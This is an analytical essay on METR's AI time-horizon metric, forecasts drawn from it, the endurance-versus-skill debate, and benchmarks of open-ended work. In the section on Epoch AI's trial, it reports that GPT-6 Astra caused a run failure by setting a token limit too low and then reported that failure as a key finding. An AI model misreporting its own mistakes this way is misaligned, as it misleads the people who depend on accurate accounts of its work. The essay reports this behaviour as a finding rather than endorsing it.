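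Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index, MCI, shows a break to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses since February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could be much better at predicting the next token without gaining as much from a long stretch of reasoning. Lewis would not expect the measures to match anyway, and compares prediction error to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

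The simplest reply to Lewis is that hours of work matter in themselves. Someone who wants a 12-hour programming task done has reason to care whether a model can do it, even if the model isn't "twice as capable" as one that can do a 5-hour task. The time horizon is therefore useful for deciding what to delegate, at least for work similar to METR's tasks, but this doesn't make hours a unit of capability.

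Some comparisons also avoid the problem by measuring how long models took to improve from one score to another. Suppose models without reasoning took a year to cover a range of scores, and reasoning models later covered the same range in five months. Rescaling the vertical axis can't change those durations, so progress over that range sped up. This method works only where both groups of models cover the same range, so it can't be used for the newest models, whose scores no earlier model reached.

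Lewis also accepts that skill in contests can have a meaningful unit. In chess, a player's strength can be defined by the odds of beating a given opponent, so doubling the strength doubles the odds. Researchers could rate models in the same way. But a model that beats another at competitive programming 999 times out of 1,000 isn't obviously a thousand times better at writing software, because it may be only slightly better each time.

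### How forecasts from the curve have fared

METR's chart became popular largely because people could use it to extrapolate future progress. Transformer quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". So far, some forecasts have been too high and others too low.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes reasonably strong arguments that had existed for very fast progress in 2025. Much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might have produced an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's measurements at the time. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days compared with about every 185 in 2024, but without the very large jumps that had seemed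 possible. METR's central estimates passed eight hours six months later, with Opus 4.6.

Cotra then made the opposite mistake in a January 2026 forecast. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a central forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

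Less than two months later, Cotra called those forecasts much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

Most of the difference between these forecasts comes from the choice of doubling time. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, the published doubling times give these horizons for the end of 2026:

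| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models from 2019) | 21 hours |
| 131 days (models from 2023, revised tasks) | 42 hours |
| 110 days (November 2026 update) | 64 hours |
| 89 days (models from 2024, revised tasks) | 114 hours |

The November report of about a work week (roughly 40 hours) is close to the second row of the table. If it is right, Cotra's central forecast in January was too low, though the result was near the top of its range. The March guess would also look too high. The comparison is rough because METR measured the later models partly on new tasks, and an error of a factor of two in either direction would cover most of the table.

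Other forecasters have combined the trends with the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. All the forecasters in the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. But METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which is a wide range for a forecast in which errors in the assumed pace compound.

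Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks such extrapolations against OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal use of AI. Some forecasters estimate a new model's time horizon from its Epoch index score, assuming the two will keep rising together. For 80% reliability, Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, are more than 100 times as long.

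A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months of growth at the November rate. Naam concludes that the extrapolations are wrong, and the gap did widen between June and October. But the companies' internal work differs from METR's tasks, so a model could have the predicted horizon on METR's tasks and still fail at much shorter tasks at OpenAI.

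## Whether longer tasks show endurance or skill

A longer time horizon shows that a model can finish work that takes people longer, but it doesn't show what improved. METR remarked in March 2025 that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than doing single steps, which suggests an answer. The strongest version of that answer is the endurance claim, which holds that models of early 2025 could already do almost every step of a long software task, and that horizons have grown since then because newer models make fewer mistakes, stay accurate for longer and repair more of the mistakes they make.

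If that is right, a model should get mixed results when it repeats the same long task, because random slips won't spoil every attempt. Its success rate should fall with task length roughly as the half-life model predicts. Scores on short questions should have risen little while horizons grew.

METR's evidence points to both endurance and skill. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a later model. The later model more often adapted after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action, which fits the endurance claim. But it also did much better on the parts that needed logical reasoning or code.

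### Running the same task again

An agent that makes random mistakes will succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, while an agent that can't do one of the steps will fail every time. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. Of the rest, it always succeeded on about half and always failed on the others.

Random slips alone would have produced far more mixed results. With a half-life of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 should have succeeded on 63% of attempts at the shortest of these tasks and 40% at the longest. Six attempts at the same task would then have all succeeded or all failed on only 3 to 7% of tasks, but this happened on about two thirds.

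If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third of tasks, about two thirds of the variance in its results came from differences between tasks and one third from differences between attempts at the same task. This probably overstates the contrast a little, because six successes in six attempts don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would get six out of six 53% of the time.

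The simplest explanation is that the tasks GPT-5 always failed required something it couldn't do. A defender of the endurance claim could reply that those tasks just had more steps, since human working time is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A model has an even chance of succeeding six times in a row on a task if its success rate is 89%, and of failing six times in a row if its success rate is 11%. At a constant error rate per step, a task with an 11% success rate would have 19 times as many steps as one with an 89% success rate.

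That is a lot of variation among tasks that take people about the same time. Khanal and colleagues compared document and programming tasks that take people equally long, and found that the programming tasks needed about three times as many tool calls. METR's tasks may vary more than that, but differences in step count probably explain only part of the agreement between attempts.

Another reply is that a lack of endurance can also cause consistent failure. An agent that always gives up after an hour will fail every task that needs two, just as if it lacked a skill. If errors become much more likely as a run goes on, an agent may complete almost all tasks below a certain length and fail almost all longer ones.

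Nguyen and Fithian found this agreement across 26 models, so it isn't peculiar to GPT-5. They had to account for it even after giving each task its own difficulty, because a task's difficulty and a model's overall ability don't fully determine how that model does on that task. For example, one model may be able to use a software library that an equally strong model can't.

Some of the agreement could come from the testing itself, because runs that start together share servers and a single fault could spoil all of them. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement among runs that started together. But the test was weak. In simulations, it detected a modest amount of extra agreement at most 13% of the time.

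### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

If endurance explained all the progress between two models, the failure rate per unit of time should have fallen by about the same factor on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a little over twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5, released three months earlier. On a task that Opus 4.5 solved 11% of the time, the success rate should therefore have risen to about 37%.

METR lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't solve every time. Success rose from 0% to 100% on one, from 0% to 83% on another, and from 25% or 50% to at least 86% on three more. It stayed at 0% on the last. These changes are much too uneven to come from a uniform fall in the failure rate.

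In four of the five tasks where scores improved, the agent has to keep optimising a program or an AI model, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this. Without the public tasks, its horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A large part of its apparent lead therefore came from a few tasks rather than from better endurance in general.

But optimisation also rewards persistence. In the discussion *tdko's shortform*, one participant attributed the difference between the two models to "utter refusal to give up when facing a task". This is only an anecdote, but a model that keeps trying could go from always failing to always succeeding without learning a new technique. A small improvement can also turn a failure into a success if the task has a pass mark.

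### The ratio between the 80% and 50% lengths

According to the half-life model, an agent's 80% length should be 0.32 times its 50% length. METR's first figures for GPT-5, as tdko reports them, were an 80% length of 25 minutes and a 50% length of 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For that 50% length, the model predicts an 80% length of 44 minutes.

One ratio is weak evidence against the prediction, even though this looks like a clear failure. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% length ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44 minutes. METR (2026) also explains that the two lengths aren't independent measurements, because both come from one curve with two fitted constants. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and lower its 80% length.

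The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made every curve slightly too flat. Zhao's fit, which doesn't contain the mistake, gives GPT-5 a ratio of 0.29 on the original tasks, close to the half-life prediction, but 0.17 on METR's revised tasks. The agent hadn't changed, so the ratio seems to depend heavily on which tasks are in the test.

Still, the ratio is below 0.32 for every leading model in Zhao's analysis, on both sets of tasks. This may be because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which makes the success rate fall more gradually with length, as in the earlier example of mixed half-lives.

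Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that task difficulty varies very widely. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard for models as typical tasks 22 times as long. In Moss's analysis, Opus 4.5 has an 80% length of about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks pull down the average. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

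METR researchers replied that some of this spread comes from errors in the human times, since many tasks were timed only twice or less. A METR statistician also allowed for varying difficulty but handled the untimed tasks differently, and got task lengths for 80% success about twice METR's. Difficulty clearly varies, but these estimates are too far apart to show by how much.

The other possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. The riskiest part may be the start, when the agent has to understand the instructions, set up its tools and find a workable approach. Gus Hamilton's analysis, which persuaded Ord of this reading, also found that as models improved, the overall failure rate fell but the shape of the curve hardly changed.

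A stable shape fits the endurance claim, under which the same process of failure happens more slowly. It also fits growing skill, because METR used largely the same tasks throughout, so their spread of difficulty would have stayed the same.

Hamilton found that people's success rate falls even more slowly than the agents' as tasks get longer. Ord sees this as an important gap between people and AI, but it may arise partly because METR's human results combine many people with different skills. Mixing skill levels flattens the curve, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

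### Using two runs to choose between the readings

Repeated runs can help decide between these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The *two-run length*, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time, is then half the ordinary 50% length. It is less than half if the failure rate falls during a run, because starting again is then riskier than carrying on, and more than half if the rate rises. This test works even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

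The constants that Zhao fitted to METR's revised tasks give these ratios:

| Model | 50% length | 80% length divided by 50% length | Two-run length divided by 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 3 h 8 min | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 4 h 1 min | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 h 9 min | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 0.14 | 0.69 |
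| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The lengths differ somewhat from METR's published ones because Zhao's method isn't identical. All the two-run ratios are above one half, which is evidence against a falling failure rate, and none of Zhao's main analyses found a model whose 95% interval supported one. Varied difficulty therefore better explains the low 80% lengths.

The evidence for a rising failure rate is more fragile. On the original tasks, the intervals for all five leading models excluded a constant rate. On the revised tasks, nine of ten excluded it, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

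Even a clear result from Zhao's method wouldn't show whether longer tasks demand endurance or skill, because METR never tests the same task at several lengths. Errors might build on one another during a run, which would be a problem of endurance. Or tasks that take people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent, perhaps because they need rarer skills.

The 80% ratio also seems to fall with newer models, from 0.22 for o3 to 0.10 for Opus 4.6, but this may not be a real trend. METR found that curves with the same slope for every model predicted unseen results better than curves with separate slopes, and a shared slope gives every model the same ratio. A few failures on easy tasks can also change the slope a lot. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% length fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% length nearly doubled,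 to over 2 hours. That would raise the ratio above 0.2.

### Whether single-step skill has stalled

The endurance claim is weakest on short questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best score on the full set was then 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured 68% for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 on a refined set of 1,000 questions (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026).

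These scores aren't strictly comparable because the questions and the use of tools differ. But a model can't improve from 8% to about 70% on separate questions just by keeping track better from one question to the next.

A recent result in mathematics is even harder to explain as endurance. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the *invariant subspace problem*. A *linear operator* is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors and preserves addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such operator maps at least one line into itself. The problem asks whether a version of this holds in infinite dimensions, where every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space would map some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself.

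The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Mathematicians missed the five-page argument for decades because the construction was hard to find, not because they couldn't sustain a long chain of reasoning.

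A short proof can still come from a long search. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the right idea on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 10,000 attempts. So persistence may have helped a great deal. But more attempts help only if the chance isn't zero and the model can recognise the right idea when it finds it.

Short-question skills haven't improved evenly. AA-Omniscience, another test from Artificial Analysis, looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In late 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

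In a long task, a wrong guess can do more harm than a blank. If a bookkeeping model doesn't know how to classify 20 of 1,000 entries and guesses on 59% of them, it puts about 12 wrong entries in the ledger. If it guesses on 4%, it puts in about one. It marks the rest as unknown, so somebody can fix them. The model that guesses less may seem to have more endurance, but its advantage is a skill it uses on single entries.

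Endurance also doesn't transfer well between kinds of work. METR reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models process images poorly. If models had become better at long tasks in general, this gap should be much smaller. Judgement can be weak even on short tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 tests.

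Endurance therefore doesn't fully explain progress since early 2025. It may still account for much of the growth in time horizons, because a large gain in skill on exam questions may not be what allowed models to complete longer software tasks.

### What counts as a single step

Tools and long reasoning make it hard to say where a step begins and ends. A model may answer one exam question after several searches, a calculation and pages of written reasoning. If an answer needs ten such steps and one error spoils it, raising accuracy per step from 78% to 97% raises the score from 8% to 74%. An apparent new skill could therefore be the result of the model working more reliably through the steps of each answer.

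It is just as easy to mistake skill for endurance. Suppose an older model needs 200 actions to write a program and a newer one needs 20, and both get 99.5% of actions right. The older model succeeds 37% of the time and the newer one 90%. On a chart of time horizons, this looks like endurance, but the newer model is no more accurate per action. It succeeds more often because its skill lets it write the program in fewer actions.

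Whether longer tasks show endurance or skill depends partly on how researchers define a step. Almost any improvement looks like better endurance if they count each token as a step, but like better skill if they count a whole exam question or program as one. A useful comparison has to fix the steps in advance and use the same ones for every model.

### An experiment to separate them

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes close to such a comparison with a simple ledger of 400 records. For each record, a model had to write a running count of the records processed, copy the record's code and a random token, and add two whole numbers. If a code had already appeared, the model had to flag a duplicate instead. Serval scored the parts of each answer separately and left the model's own mistakes in its history.

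The main model was Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off. In 20 runs, it never lost count, and its error rate on copying and adding did not clearly rise. But its error rate on duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. A single score for the whole task would have hidden this difference.

Later steps were harder, although the instruction stayed the same, so even the rise in duplicate errors wasn't simply fatigue. The model was no worse at recognising a code from 5 or 40 records earlier in the second half than in the first. The new errors came from repeats of codes seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only appear late, and from new codes wrongly flagged as duplicates. By then the model also had more codes to confuse with one another.

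Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, while its copying and adding changed much less. In another test, Serval changed one written count by 10, and the error persisted in every run. Reminding the model of the correct count before each later record fixed the error within two steps. This suggests that endurance is at least partly a set of narrower abilities, such as keeping track of a changing value, although the evidence comes from a small model doing easy work.

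A fuller experiment would vary length and difficulty separately. Researchers could build tasks from 5, 20, 80 or 320 steps of the same kind, with every step requiring the model to remember the same amount. They could then keep the length at 20 steps and make the steps harder. If newer models outperform older ones mainly when easy tasks are long, endurance explains the gain. If they already do better on short tasks with hard steps, and their lead on easy tasks doesn't grow with length, skill explains it.

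Researchers would also need to test each step alone, many times, with a correct history. This would show whether an older model can never do a step or only sometimes gets it wrong. Here is how the calculation might work for an invented 50-step task:

| Model | Accuracy on a step tested alone | Success expected if accuracy stays the same | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 99% | 61% | 30% |
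| Newer | 99.5% | 78% | 70% |

The improvement from 30% to 70% comes partly from better accuracy on isolated steps and partly from losing less accuracy during the task. On a logarithmic scale, where the two parts add up to the total, they account for about 30% and 70% of the gain, respectively. If the older model's 1% error rate came from always failing the same few steps, the first part would reflect new skill. If the errors were scattered at random, it would reflect fewer slips, and the endurance claim would explain the whole gain.

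Dividing a task into steps does the planning for the model, so researchers would also need a version in which the model gets only the goal. If the older model can do every step but fails without a plan, it lacks a skill that tests of the separate steps would not measure.

For realistic work, Zhao suggests running an agent repeatedly on longer and longer opening parts of the same task, and planting errors to test whether it recovers. Researchers could also return an older agent to the point where it first went wrong, correct the history and let it try that step again 20 times. If it usually succeeded, the original failure was probably a slip or an effect of its earlier mistakes. If it failed every time, more endurance would not have helped.

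## How far the gains carry over to open-ended work

Reinforcement learning and self-checking did much to lengthen the tasks that models can finish, but both need results that can be checked quickly, so the gains may be smaller on open-ended work. A shopkeeper can quickly check a model's bookkeeping against a bank statement. If the shopkeeper asks the model whether to open a second shop, nobody will know for a year or two whether the advice was good, and even then a failure may have been bad luck. Benchmarks can hide this difference because, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, most of them use easily checked tasks.

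### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 whole projects, most of them taken from freelancers' past work. The projects came mostly through the freelancing platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

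Three people compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

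People judge these projects because no program can, so the rise is the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond work that is easy to check. The rise was probably less abrupt than it looks, because the grading gives no partial credit. When the judges compared agents with one another in 2025, newer models generally did better than older ones, although none passed more than 3% of projects.

The scores are still far below what METR's time horizons suggest. With the slope used in the earlier example, GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours implies a 27% chance of success on an 11.5-hour task. A horizon of one work week, reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra, implies a 75% chance. On the freelance projects, GPT-5's odds of success were about 21 times worse than predicted, and GPT-6 Astra's were about 11 times worse. The comparison is rough because the projects vary widely in length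 and the freelancers reported their own hours.

The failures in 2025 were often basic. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Examples included an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes and a house that looked different in each picture. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and fix their own work, especially when this required looking at the result or trying it out.

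The index leaves out work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can do all remote work. Judges spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to notice a missing soundtrack but perhaps not a flaw that appears after a week of use.

### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. They graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

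In the November round, Hong found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Meeting 65% of the criteria is much less useful than it sounds because, as with the ten-token answers, a model that meets each of ten criteria independently with 65% probability meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82%, it meets all ten 14% of the time. The criteria also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

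In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer produced a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. In the November round, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

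No model met the standard on any task, partly because of which tasks were left in the test. Epoch AI had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the test no matter how much of the staff's work they take over.

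### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

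Both results can be true if work can meet the bar without being useful, just as a student's research proposal can deserve a pass without anybody wanting to carry it out. Together, the results suggest that models are getting better at designing tests but aren't yet saving METR's researchers any work.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments, to test Opus 5.5 in September. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so if the standard is agreement with human ratings, a low score could mean that a model reasons badly or that it reasonably disagrees with the raters. People's agreement with the ratings is a useful comparison, but it can't distinguish between those two cases.

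METR saw the same contrast in individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". It based this judgement largely on a contest to train a small language model quickly, with performance measured by time and loss.

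Progress on judgement is also hard to measure over time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. An expert has to read every proposed test, and experts may raise their standards as the proposals improve.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can avoid inventing tasks by recording how agents do on the work that employees give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for research tasks that agents finished without human help:

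| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are large, but the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the running of trained models. Code is usually easier to test than most research decisions, so a task can be easy to check and still be hard for an agent.

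OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim can be true even though agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because the intern's tasks are well defined and a person directs the work.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents as producing over three days of research output for each day of human work. OpenAI's own word was "effort", which also includes time agents spend on failed work.

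Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal figures. Another benchmark estimate, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's success rates offer a rough check on the first of these. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives these lengths:

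| | 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes is therefore plausible. The 80% lengths are much less certain than the 50% ones because they lie far below two hours, the shortest length in OpenAI's figures. They suggest that the 80% length hardly grew while the 50% length more than doubled. That fits Naam's finding that the gap widened, but it also shows that the finding depends heavily on choosing 80%. At 50%, a benchmark horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times the internal length, compared with 33 times at 80%.

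Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index, the source of the benchmark estimates, may be a poor guide to time horizons.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam uses. Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be converted into a task length.

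The remaining objection is that some internal tasks are impossible, which would reduce an agent's 80% length much more than its 50% length. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate, perhaps because the necessary data doesn't exist. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the slope from the earlier example, this would cut its 80% length to a fifth, but its 50% length only to two thirds. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% length. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a company can't always recognise them in advance.

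Unlike METR's, a company's estimates of how long tasks take humans presumably assume someone who knows the project, so the same task would count as shorter inside the company. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold success rates down. These objections could explain much of the 33-fold ratio, but they are less convincing as a full explanation of the 18-fold ratio at 50% success, where a few impossible tasks make little difference.

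### Whether success falls with length in other jobs

Inside OpenAI, doubling the length of a task lowered success by about 11 percentage points in October. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ordinary jobs, found that it made far less difference. The study tested 41 models on about 12,000 examples of work, based on more than 6,000 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience made over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

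Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The researchers then fitted a curve like METR's:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀(T)

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer and T is how long the task takes a person. They found a β of −0.27. A task on which models succeed 60% of the time thus drops to about 53% if it becomes ten times longer. When they fitted the same formula to METR's original data, β was −1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%.

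In about half of the job families, task length had no statistically clear effect. The slope for computing and mathematical work was −0.29, almost the same as the overall slope, so the gap between these results and METR's isn't mainly due to a difference between software and other jobs.

Mertens and colleagues tested several other explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changed its slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference.

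The design of the test is a more likely cause. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. Models didn't have to open files, use software or talk to anyone. A memo may take a person two days of meetings and reading, but a model that gets all the facts in the prompt may only have to write one page. The study is therefore good evidence that models can produce acceptable written work in many occupations, but weak evidence that they can stay accurate over many dependent steps.

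The flat curve also makes progress look much faster by one measure than by another. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025, and their failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. But in the same fit, the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model that gains two points can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate.

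In this study, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes, even though the best models at the end of the period succeeded on 90-minute tasks over 70% of the time. Models with the 80% lengths of 9 and 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios could therefore still succeed fairly often on much longer work.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters had their biggest advantage on short tasks, and it shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every length. This somewhat weakens the view that model size is the main reason models can sustain long tasks, though Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could carry out more steps in a row before failing.

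Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues. The projection covers written tasks for which a model could plausibly save a worker time, not whole jobs. In autumn 2025, leading models were producing acceptable answers to most of these written tasks, but no agent could deliver more than 2.5% of the freelance projects.

### Missing context, judgement or reliability

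An agent may fail at real work because it lacks information that employees have, such as which experiments failed last year or which customer always pays late. This probably explains part of the gap inside companies. It explains much less of the Remote Labor Index results, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to do each project. It also doesn't explain Epoch AI's failed pilot experiment, because GPT-6 Astra had itself set the token limit that kept the runs from returning an answer.

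Poor judgement fits that failure better. It also fits the cluttered chart, Mythos 5's choice of measures and OpenAI researchers' complaints in interviews about their agents' research judgement. But "judgement" covers several skills that may improve at different rates. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

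Some failures also have causes other than misjudging what the client wants. An agent that delivers an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one may have lacked a tool that could make longer videos, or may never have checked the length. Such failures should become rarer as agents get better at handling images, video and files, and this may account for some of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index since 2025.

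The higher success rate that Naam requires doesn't explain most of the gap with benchmarks, since the gap is still about 18-fold at a 50% success rate. But random mistakes could also shorten the length of task completed 50% of the time, so unreliability may still contribute to the gap. Its effect is harder to assess without repeated runs of the same internal task.

An agent can make up for unreliability with repeated attempts, but these help less when it is poor at judging the results. If an agent writes a working program half the time, and good tests exist, software can run the agent ten times and keep a version that passes. If it designs a good experiment half the time, somebody still has to read the ten proposals and recognise a good one. For now, this probably has to be a person, because the models in Epoch AI's trial preferred their own output to better human work.

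## Whether the result amounts to general intelligence

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the same model could complete only about a fifth of ordinary freelance projects to a professional standard. Whether such a model counts as *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, depends on the test, and researchers have never agreed on one. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers even dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" each mean.

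### Breadth of tasks

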